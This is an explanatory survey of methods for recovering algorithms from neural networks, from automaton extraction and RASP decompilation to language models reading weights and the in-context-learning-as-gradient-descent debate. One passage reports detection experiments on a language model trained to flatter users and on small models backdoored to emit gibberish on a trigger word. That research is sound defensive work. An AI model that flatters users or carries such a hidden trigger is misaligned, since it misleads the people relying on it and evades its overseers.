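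The method didn't find a good automaton for the email network. It produced one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network. The strings that the network misclassified support this suspicion, because they show that the network hadn't learned the simple rule.

An automaton extracted this way mainly describes the network's behaviour. L* infers the states from the network's answers, so two networks that always give the same answers should produce the same automaton, even if they differ internally. For the same reason, the approach also works on other architectures, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) shows for transformers.

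### From hidden states to Python

An automaton is a table of transitions, and large tables are hard to read. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) added a search for the formulas behind the table. Its method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and returns a short Python program.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task with perfect test accuracy. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that produces the same outputs. This is possible because one can rotate or stretch the hidden state without changing the network's behaviour, as long as one adjusts the weights on either side to compensate.

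The next step turns the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. Suppose an activation only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the activation probably encodes those whole numbers. In other networks the hidden states form 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, which MIPS converts to one, two or three bits. Either way, the network's update rule becomes a table that maps whole numbers or bits to new ones. Symbolic regression then replaces the table with code by searching for the simplest formula that fits it.

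For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, or two bits. If x and y are the next bits of the two numbers and c is the stored bit that matters for the next step, the program amounts to

output = 1 if x + y + c is odd, otherwise 0

new c = 1 if x + y + c is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is column addition as children learn it, with c as the carry. If all three bits are 1, the output and the new carry are both 1, because three is 11 in binary.

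The simplification step makes the code much easier to read. One network added up the last five numbers it had received. Without simplification, its program had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and every round updated most of them using formulas that combined several of the others. With simplification, the variables just held the last five numbers, and the program added them.

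Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after dropping any that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given only examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Some failures came from noisy hidden states, where a few wrong entries in the table made the search for a formula fail. Others came from networks that store a continuous quantity. MIPS found no program for any of the tasks of finding the most frequent digit so far, and it solved running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8.

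These programs are better candidates for explaining their networks than code written from examples alone, because MIPS builds their variables from the networks' hidden states. But a network with four clusters allows 24 ways of assigning two bits to them, and MIPS keeps whichever gives the shortest program. Part of the alignment map therefore depends on a preference for short programs. The team judged success by the programs' outputs. For the binary adder, they also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds numbers of any length. That proof covers only the program, so the network might still make mistakes on numbers longer than those it was trained on.

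### Translating a transformer into RASP

For transformers, the obvious target is a language built around attention. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced one in 2021, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Its operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a tool called Tracr can compile RASP programs into transformer weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse and decompiles transformers trained in the ordinary way into RASP programs.

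They wanted to test a conjecture about length generalisation, the ability of a network trained on short inputs to handle longer ones. Earlier work had suggested that transformers generalise this way on tasks that have a short RASP program. But the existence of such a program doesn't show that a trained network runs it.

Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP. A program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position in the text, `token` is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the symbol there, and `pos` marks the position in the same way. Three kinds of operation then perform most of the computation.

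*Select* compares positions. It takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a table of numbers A, and gives every pair of positions a score:

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

If q and k are both `token`, this looks up the entry of A for the symbols at positions i and s.

*Aggregate* uses these scores to collect information. For position i, it turns the scores of all positions up to i into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of some variable w:

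v(i) = Σ a(i, s) w(s), where a(i, s) = exp α(i, s) / Σ exp α(i, s′)

Both sums run over the positions up to i. Together, select and aggregate do what an attention head does. Without a select, every position gets the same weight.

*Element-wise operations* apply the same function separately at each position, as an MLP does. At the end, a projection turns the remaining variables into scores for the possible next symbols.

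Translating a network into a program depends on the residual stream being a sum. Each term in the sum can become a separate variable, as long as nothing mixes the terms in a complicated way. Layer normalisation mixes them because it divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation, which depends on all the terms at once. Huang and colleagues therefore replace that division with multiplication by fixed numbers. They prove that if a GPT-2-style transformer behaves exactly the same after this change, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same outputs, and they show how to write that program from the weights.

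In the first layer, a head can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions, so it becomes four selects. It then collects tokens and positions, which gives two new variables, and the MLP adds more. Each later layer does the same with all the variables it receives, so every path through the network gets its own variable. The rows and columns of the tables usually stand for symbols or positions, however many hidden dimensions the network has. A person can see from such a table, for instance, that each symbol attends to the next larger number.

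The extracted program is long. In a network with four heads per layer, if every MLP operation takes a single input, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head compares every variable with every other, so the fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, selects. The complete program has 16,201,616 lines. It is exact, but it explains the network no better than the forward pass does.

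### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the 16 million lines by first removing whole connections between heads and MLPs, then separating the remaining connections into paths, and finally removing individual comparisons between queries and keys.

To decide what to remove, they give each connection a gate. When a gate is closed, the receiving component gets a constant instead of the sender's output. Training adjusts the gates, the constants and the fixed numbers that replace layer normalisation. The training objective penalises differences from the original network's outputs and adds a penalty for each open gate. A larger penalty on open gates gives a shorter program that matches the network less closely.

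The remaining operations may still contain arbitrary tables and functions. The method tries to replace them with primitives from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". It keeps a replacement only if the program still behaves like the network. Across the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. For the others, a person has to look at the table or at sample inputs and outputs.

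Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. They accept programs that reach 90% and choose the shortest of them. The average match accuracy was 95%. Allowing disagreement on up to one input in ten is generous, although a single differing prediction in a long sequence counts as a mismatch.

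Some parts of the final program don't come directly from the network's weights. The procedure learns the constants, and it retrains the MLPs when it splits them into parts with one input each. Both steps aim to reproduce the network's outputs, so some of the agreement between the program and the network comes from fitting. But the procedure mostly removes parts of an exact translation, so it has much less freedom than someone writing a new program to match the outputs.

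### What the programs compute

The 16,201,616 lines belong to a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. Pruning leaves three. The first averages `token` over all positions with equal weights, the second uses the result as scores, and the third predicts the symbol with the highest score. For the string *a b a c a*, ignoring the markers around the input, the average is 3/5 for *a* and 1/5 each for *b* and *c*, so the program predicts *a*. For a one-layer network that does the same task, pruning reduced the program from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

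Copying a string is more complicated. The network sees a list of different numbers followed by a separator, and has to write the list again. Slightly simplified, its program is:

```
s1 = select(key = pos, query = pos, key is one before query)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(key = a1, query = token, key equals query)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
scores = project(a2)
prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
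```

The first two lines record, at every position, which symbol came just before it. The next two find the position in the original list where that preceding symbol matches the current one, and fetch the symbol at that position. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has written 14, 23, so the current symbol is 23. In the original list, 6 comes right after 23, so the network writes 6. The bias in the last line makes the network stop when nothing is left to copy.

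Researchers had already found this mechanism in language models, where they call it an induction head, and others had predicted it for this task. Here an automatic procedure found it. The program also shows why the numbers must all be different. If 23 appeared twice, with different neighbours, the lookup would find two places, with nothing to determine which one to use. None of the networks trained to copy strings with many repetitions succeeded on longer inputs.

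Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It counts opening and closing brackets, allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are open, and allows the string to end when the counts are equal. The networks for depths two and twelve use variants of this that give opening and closing brackets different weights in the average, which makes the later steps more complicated. A programmer would be unlikely to choose unequal weights, so the method is evidently picking up details of particular networks.

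The programs were fairly stable. For 17 of 21 networks, runs with different penalties kept sets of connections that were either the same or nested inside one another. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random starts on the most-frequent-symbol task. All ten gave the same program even though pruning left seven different sets of connections, so the networks ran the same algorithm (the "what") in different places (the "where").

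### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised to the longer inputs, and decompilation produced a program for all eight. On three others (copying with repetitions, telling whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition), no network generalised and decompilation failed. The team also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. Networks generalised on 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded for 9 of the 14. It failed for the three languages on which networks did not generalise.

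On this basis, Huang and colleagues argue that a failed decompilation is a finding about the network. A network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of shortcuts, so there is no short program to extract. The failure could also mean that a short program exists but the method can't find it.

Their own results include exceptions in both directions. They trained ten networks with the same design on each of the eight tasks, changing only the random start:

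| Task | Decompiled | Generalised to longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit, three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, every pair of neighbours unique | 7 | 10 |
| Copying, every symbol unique | 7 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 8 |

The two columns are close overall, but at least three networks generalised and didn't decompile, and at least three decompiled without generalising. The second group don't count against the method, which is meant to match the network, not the task. A short program can make the same mistakes on long inputs as the network does, so poor generalisation doesn't imply that no short program exists.

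On the formal languages, the network for brackets up to three deep generalised perfectly but failed to decompile, while the networks for depths two, four and twelve all decompiled. It would be odd if only the three-deep network had no orderly procedure. This network and the other four generalising networks that failed all did so because their behaviour changed too much without true layer normalisation. These networks may use layer normalisation as part of their algorithm. If so, they could be running a short procedure that D-RASP cannot express.

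The comparison between good and bad generalisers also has a confounding factor. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, and a network that generalises badly may behave erratically on long inputs. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. When the programs only had to match on the short inputs, three of the six networks could be decompiled. Their original failure was due to their behaviour on long inputs and was weak evidence of how they solved short ones. The other three still could not be decompiled, which fits the team's interpretation better. When the team kept the original layer normalisation, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, which also fits that interpretation better.

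More failures on networks that generalise badly wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. Failure on a network known to run a short RASP program would count against the method. Tracr can supply such networks, but compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so the test would be easier than one on an ordinary network. It would also count against the method if someone found by hand a short D-RASP program for one of the five generalising networks on which it failed. A program that passed the 90% threshold would lose credibility if it mispredicted the network's output on new kinds of input or after a change to the network's activations.

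Until there are results of this kind, a successful decompilation is much more informative than a failed one, because it gives people a specific program to test further. A failed decompilation is weak evidence about any single network, even if the pattern across tasks supports the link between short programs and generalisation.

Another way to avoid failures is to change the network before training. *Weights to Code* (2026) does this with a transformer designed to compute in discrete steps.

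### Programs for single attention heads

A whole language model probably won't reduce to a few lines of RASP. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead wrote a program for each attention head, covering all 1,664 heads in four language models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a three-billion-parameter version of Llama.

The researchers recorded how each head distributed its attention over the words of simple children's stories. They gave a summary of each head's strongest attention weights to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. Claude revised each function once after seeing where it had predicted well and badly. The whole library of functions cost about $150 to produce.

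The team scored each program by comparing its attention weights with the real head's. They took the smaller of the two weights at each position, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. BERT's heads, which can attend to both earlier and later words, were harder to fit.

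For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program Claude had written for another head did better than the one written for that head. In TinyLlama, choosing the best program from the whole library raised the average score by 39 percentage points. Some programs are evidently general enough to describe many heads. But a good fit is easier to find in a large library, which weakens the case that Claude understood each head from its data.

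Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best-fitting ones. At best, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time the first 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced. This shows that the programs contain information about what the heads attend to.

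Deleting the heads is a stronger baseline. In GPT-2 and Llama, programs preserved perplexity better than deletion at every fraction of heads the team tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were removed. On multiple-choice questions, replacing up to 30% or 40% of the heads did little harm, but deletion did about as well as the programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were removed. Many of the best-fitting programs just attend to the first word of the text, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads these programs describe contribute very little. Replacing such a head without hurting performance is weak evidence that the program explains anything important.

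Even a perfect program of this kind would leave out much of what a head does. It would predict where the head attends without describing what information the head carries over or how it computes the attention pattern from its input activations.

### Language models that read weights

The newest approach is to give a network's weights to a language model and ask it what the network does. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks, and could also write working networks directly as lists of numbers. Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated some of the experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they confirmed the main results for the games they tried and investigated how the models did it.

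Their most striking result concerns Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. They gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a Breakout network, along with the game's rules and source code, and asked each model to translate the network into Python. The team let the models analyse the weights with Python but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

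The two models produced the same explanation of the network. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four others compute the column where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle to that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. The models could still produce matching programs when given no information about the game.

However, this network was never trained. Astra wrote it, and its design notes described the same plan that the two models later recovered. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero, and many were in the hundreds, so its units worked like on/off switches. By contrast, a Breakout network trained in the usual way had almost no zeros, and its typical weight was about 0.08. Goworek and colleagues describe the written networks as compiled programs. Decompiling one shows that a language model can reverse another language model's translation,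 but it provides little evidence about whether trained networks contain programs that anyone could read this way.

The writing experiments also suggest that the models start from a program. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the networks it wrote scored about 31. Models could write their strategies as code a generation before they could turn them into good weights. The written networks are also much weaker when the task has no obvious program. Astra's networks recognised about 50% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network of the same size.

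Trained networks are therefore the more important test. Takehi and colleagues had trained networks on four games, and in the replication Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. As a control, Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. Both models fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on shuffled weights as on real ones, so it was probably guessing.

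The control doesn't show which part of the arrangement the models use, because shuffling destroys all of it. In these networks, every first-layer weight belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, such as the player or a hazard. If an object never appears on some square, training leaves the weights for that object there near their small starting values. A picture of the weight sizes therefore shows where objects appear in the game, and a person can often recognise Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze from it.

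To test whether Astra could recover a game's mechanics as well as its layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and gave Astra three attempts at each. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole with nine holes, in which the player hits a mole by walking to it and then choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network, with much less training, had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was not simply guessing. But it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row, but never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and called the game Frogger. In the third game, up and down fire shots, which Astra identified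 in one of three attempts. Overall, it recovered the layout but mostly missed the mechanics, which an algorithmic explanation has to describe.

A different control shows that some of the wrong answers come from assumptions about how a dataset's labels are ordered. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, without tools or class names. One had learned CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. Opus 5.5 named the dataset and noticed that the final layer separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed then reordered the outputs, which doesn't change how the network processes an image. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups, but it assigned the wrong classes to individual outputs because it had relied on the usual label order. When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Opus 5.5's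 best guess was still CIFAR-10, though with 45% confidence instead of 90%, apparently because the network's size and shape were enough to suggest the answer.

Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that Astra without tools could reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. The game networks have about 17,000, which is further reason to think that Astra identifies them from their labelled first layer rather than by tracing the whole computation.

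With language models, success has been limited to noticing that something is unusual. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) lists an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which Astra had to pick out a language model trained to flatter its users. It failed all four times with the weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs of models once it could inspect their attention patterns. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain trigger word. Reading only the weights, Astra identified the altered model in all ten attempts when the harmful examples had been present throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came at the end. It did not find the trigger or work out what the model would do in any of these attempts.

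## Comparing outputs with a known algorithm: the case of in-context learning

Researchers can also take a candidate algorithm from a textbook, run it on the same inputs as the network, and check whether the outputs match. They have done this most thoroughly for in-context learning, in which a trained network learns a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) followed by the number 3, a network that answers 6 has learned the doubling rule from two examples.

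In late 2022, two groups proposed that the forward pass of such a network performs gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train networks. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a model's weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. On this account, the large network holds a much smaller model in its activations and trains it on the examples in the prompt.

### One attention layer as one step of learning

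Take the simplest possible small model, which predicts y as w times x. Its squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

One step of gradient descent subtracts the slope of this error, multiplied by a step size η:

w_1 = w_0 − η Σ (w_0 x_i − y_i) x_i

If w starts at zero, then w_1 = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for a new input q is

w_1 q = η Σ y_i x_i q

An attention head computes something very similar. It scores each example by multiplying a query by a key, then adds up the examples' values, weighted by their scores. Linear attention leaves out softmax, the step that normally makes the weights positive and add up to 1. If the query is q, the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i, and the output weight is η, a linear attention head computes

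η Σ y_i (x_i q)

which is the same expression.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent from w = 0 sets w to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and predicts 3. The attention head computes scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so its output is also 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The least-squares solution is w = 2, which fits both examples exactly and predicts 6, so the single step moves w halfway to the solution.

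This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which gives explicit weights for inputs and outputs of any dimension and shows how to stack layers. Each layer subtracts the latest change in each example's prediction from that example's y, so the next layer works on the remaining error. After the first step, the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer then adds 0.5 to w, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

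The outputs agree exactly for every prompt, but the intermediate values can differ. Gradient descent computes w = 1 and then multiplies by 3. Attention, as programmers usually implement it, computes the scores 3 and 6 and never produces w. Von Oswald and colleagues also point out that a single layer does the same arithmetic as kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts by weighting known labels by how similar their inputs are to the new input. They prefer to call it gradient descent because the smoothing description doesn't extend to several layers that successively reduce an error.

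### What each kind of evidence can support

Claims that transformers "do gradient descent" can mean that they can implement it, that they learn to implement it, or only that they behave like it. The evidence for these claims also differs:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that would run the algorithm | This kind of network can implement it | Whether any trained network has such weights |
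| A proof that training reaches such weights | Networks trained this way learn to implement it | Networks and data that break the proof's assumptions |
| Matching outputs | The network behaves like the algorithm on the inputs tested | How the network produces its outputs |
| Matching progress layer by layer | The network approaches its answer at the algorithm's pace | Whether each layer carries out the algorithm's steps |

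Proving that a transformer can implement an algorithm doesn't show that training will produce it, because transformers can implement many algorithms. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a fixed number of layers can perform one gradient step on one example. They proved the same for one update of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights and has a direct formula for its solution. The ridge update needs more activations, and their number grows with the square of the input's dimension.

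### Small networks trained on regression

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on random linear problems with eight-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples per prompt. Their main network had 16 layers. Its predictions agreed closely with those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The network's predictions were much less close to those of nearest-neighbour methods, one step of gradient descent, or one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time.

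Prompts with fewer than eight examples are particularly informative, because many settings of the small model's weights then fit the examples perfectly and different methods give different settings. Standard least squares gives the setting with the smallest overall size, and the network's predictions matched those from that setting. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the predictions matched ridge regression with the mathematically optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

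These close matches are weak evidence of the procedure the network uses. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, and on these problems the most accurate predictor is least squares or ridge regression. Any network that learns the task well enough will therefore match them, whatever it does internally. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, placing their output comparisons at Marr's computational level and leaving the algorithmic level open.

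Smaller networks are more revealing because they can't reach the best predictor. With one layer, the closest match was a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. With two to four layers it was ridge regression, and with eight or more it was least squares. Some method in any comparison will be the closest match, so the one-layer result in particular is weak evidence for gradient descent.

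The team trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to recover the sum of the y_i x_i and the least-squares weights from the activations of a network solving four-dimensional problems. The sum became recoverable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. Probes did much worse on a control network trained with the same fixed weights in every problem, so the result wasn't just due to powerful probes. But gradient descent and ridge regression both need the sum before they can produce the weights, so the order doesn't distinguish them. Successful probes also don't show that the network uses these quantities, and testing that requires intervening on the activations.

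Von Oswald and colleagues studied a simpler network and could compare its weights directly. They trained one linear attention layer on noiseless problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with one gradient step with a tuned step size. The two gave nearly the same predictions and responded alike to small changes in the query. After a correction for scale, the trained weights visibly resembled the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer that performed just as well. When they widened the range of inputs beyond that used in training, the errors of the layer and of gradient descent grew together.

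This is good evidence that the trained layer implements the construction, since it covers the weights as well as the outputs, and includes inputs on which the algorithm itself does badly. It weakens with depth. Networks with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent, so the team compared them with a variant they call GD++. Before each step, GD++ transforms the inputs by

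x_j ← (I − γXXᵀ) x_j

where X holds all the example inputs and I is the identity matrix. With a suitable γ, this shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which evens out the error's curvature and lets gradient descent converge faster. The fit was then almost perfect. For the five-layer network, however, the researchers had to tune a step size and a γ for every layer, ten numbers in all, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. With softmax and layer normalisation, which real transformers have, the match was also worse.

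Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, analysed a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with normally distributed inputs. They proved that the layer achieves the lowest possible training error when it performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix replaces the step size so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the matrix reduces to a single step size. For n examples in d dimensions, with the error averaged over examples, this step size is n/(n + d + 1). It is 10/21, or about 0.48, for ten examples in ten dimensions, and it approaches 1 as examples are added.

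A proof about the minimum of the training error doesn't guarantee that training reaches it, but Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett soon proved that it does for the single layer. A linear attention layer can do little except add up products of its inputs, which makes the result less surprising. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues mostly proved a weaker result, that certain weight settings which perform several preconditioned steps are critical points, where the training error has zero slope but may not be at its minimum. Their experiments with three layers agreed with the predicted structure.

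Even when the best network performs gradient steps, they can differ from those of plain gradient descent. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-layer linear transformer with the same weights in both layers, on two-dimensional problems. With fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the optimal weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so the steps no longer follow the direction of plain gradient descent.

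### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Deeper networks allow a comparison of speed. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that transformers converge too quickly for gradient descent. They propose that transformers use a second-order method, meaning one that takes account of the error's curvature as well as its slope. Their main example is an iterative form of Newton's method. For the one-weight problem, it repeatedly improves an estimate M of 1/S, where S = Σ x_i²:

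M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

and sets w_k = M_k Σ x_i y_i. In the example above, S is 5, so the right value of M is 0.2. Starting from M = 0.1, the next estimate is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The predictions are then:

| Newton iterations | Prediction | Gradient steps needed for the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.977 | 8 |

In this example, gradient descent makes every prediction that Newton's method makes, but later. The two methods differ in how many of their steps correspond to each layer of the network, so comparing final answers or showing that the network's answers improve from layer to layer would not distinguish them.

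Fu and colleagues measured this in a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer trained on 20-dimensional problems with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new output step for that layer. They then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors were most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially from layer to layer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

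The team also tried problems in which half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others. This slows gradient descent because a step size small enough for the steep directions is far too small for the shallow ones. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still closely matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had on the easier problems. A fixed preconditioning matrix couldn't explain this, because the steep directions were different in every prompt.

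This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method, also kept pace with the layers. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run Newton's method, but their construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained layers each matched three iterations, so the trained network isn't simply running that construction. The new output steps, which required extra training, may also extract more from a layer than the rest of the network uses.

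The comparison can at least give a different result for a different network. When the team trained an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same problems, its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer. The LSTM also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as gradient descent does when it processes examples one at a time.

Defenders of gradient descent can reply that they had already found plain gradient descent too slow for deep networks and introduced GD++ for that reason. Vladymyrov and colleagues, including von Oswald, later showed that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge just as fast. Fu and colleagues read that result as support for their own view. Much of the disagreement is now about whether a gradient method that uses the examples in the prompt to correct for curvature should still be called gradient descent. Judging such a claim requires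 the update formula, because the name now covers methods with very different speeds.

Another argument concerns whether the model is large enough to run the proposed algorithm. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) studies fitting a straight line, which has an intercept and a slope. A simplified version of gradient descent that adjusts only one parameter needed four steps to perform about as well as a direct solution. The small transformer apparently lacks room for four steps, but that estimate relies on one known construction, and a more compact one might exist.

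These comparisons all use random problems, on which many good methods agree. A harsher test is to alter a prompt so that one method fails, and see whether the other fails too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that such attacks transfer poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and between transformers trained from different random initial weights. So networks that perform the same task may not share one algorithm across all inputs, even if they give similar outputs on ordinary ones.

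### Softmax attention and kernels

Most of the theory omits softmax, although including it changes the calculation. With the same queries, keys and values as in the example above, softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, which gives a weighted average of the labels, 3.9, before any output weight.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the account to softmax by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. One gradient step from zero on a linear model weights each label by the product x_i q. If the model works on features defined by a kernel, the step weights each label by the kernel's value for x_i and q. For inputs of length 1, the exponential inside softmax is proportional to the Gaussian kernel. Softmax also divides by the sum of the exponentials, which the researchers interpret as a step size that adapts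 to the prompt, becoming smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

They tested this on classification, which is closer to what language models do than predicting a continuous number. Each prompt held 100 labelled points in five dimensions, divided into five classes according to which of five hidden directions was closest. They fitted two constants, one for the kernel's width and one for the step size. On each prompt, the kernel step then gave almost the same loss and correct-class probability as a trained one-layer network. A kernel step with the best fixed step size was about as accurate as the network but had a higher loss, because it was less confident. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect of the adaptive step size.

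The researchers found that networks with the same architecture can solve the task in two ways. Most of the networks used "selection", attending to the examples nearest the query and copying their labels. Others used "elimination", attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels.

The extension brings the theory closer to real transformers, but it also makes "gradient descent" a less specific description. A single step of kernel gradient descent from zero is a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity, and one softmax attention layer that reads labels naturally computes a weighted vote too. The description is more informative when it predicts something that a weighted vote doesn't, such as how several layers successively reduce the remaining error.

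### Language models trained on text

The networks discussed so far were trained on prompts full of regression or classification examples, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue that researchers have blurred this difference, and that showing that some transformer can simulate gradient descent is little evidence that a pretrained one does.

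Their simplest argument is based on the order of the examples. Standard gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't affect the result. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied more than the outputs of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common methods that can depend on order.

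The team then compared prompting with fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the model's own weights, using the same one to eight examples from four datasets. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how similar the probabilities of those shared tokens were. Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed with each other more than either did with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news dataset, its accuracy rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512.

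Shen and colleagues also note that at LLaMA's size, some of the weight matrices von Oswald and colleagues constructed would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's real weights are much denser. This argument is weaker, because a network could store the same quantities in a different coordinate system, where the weights for the same algorithm would have few zeros.

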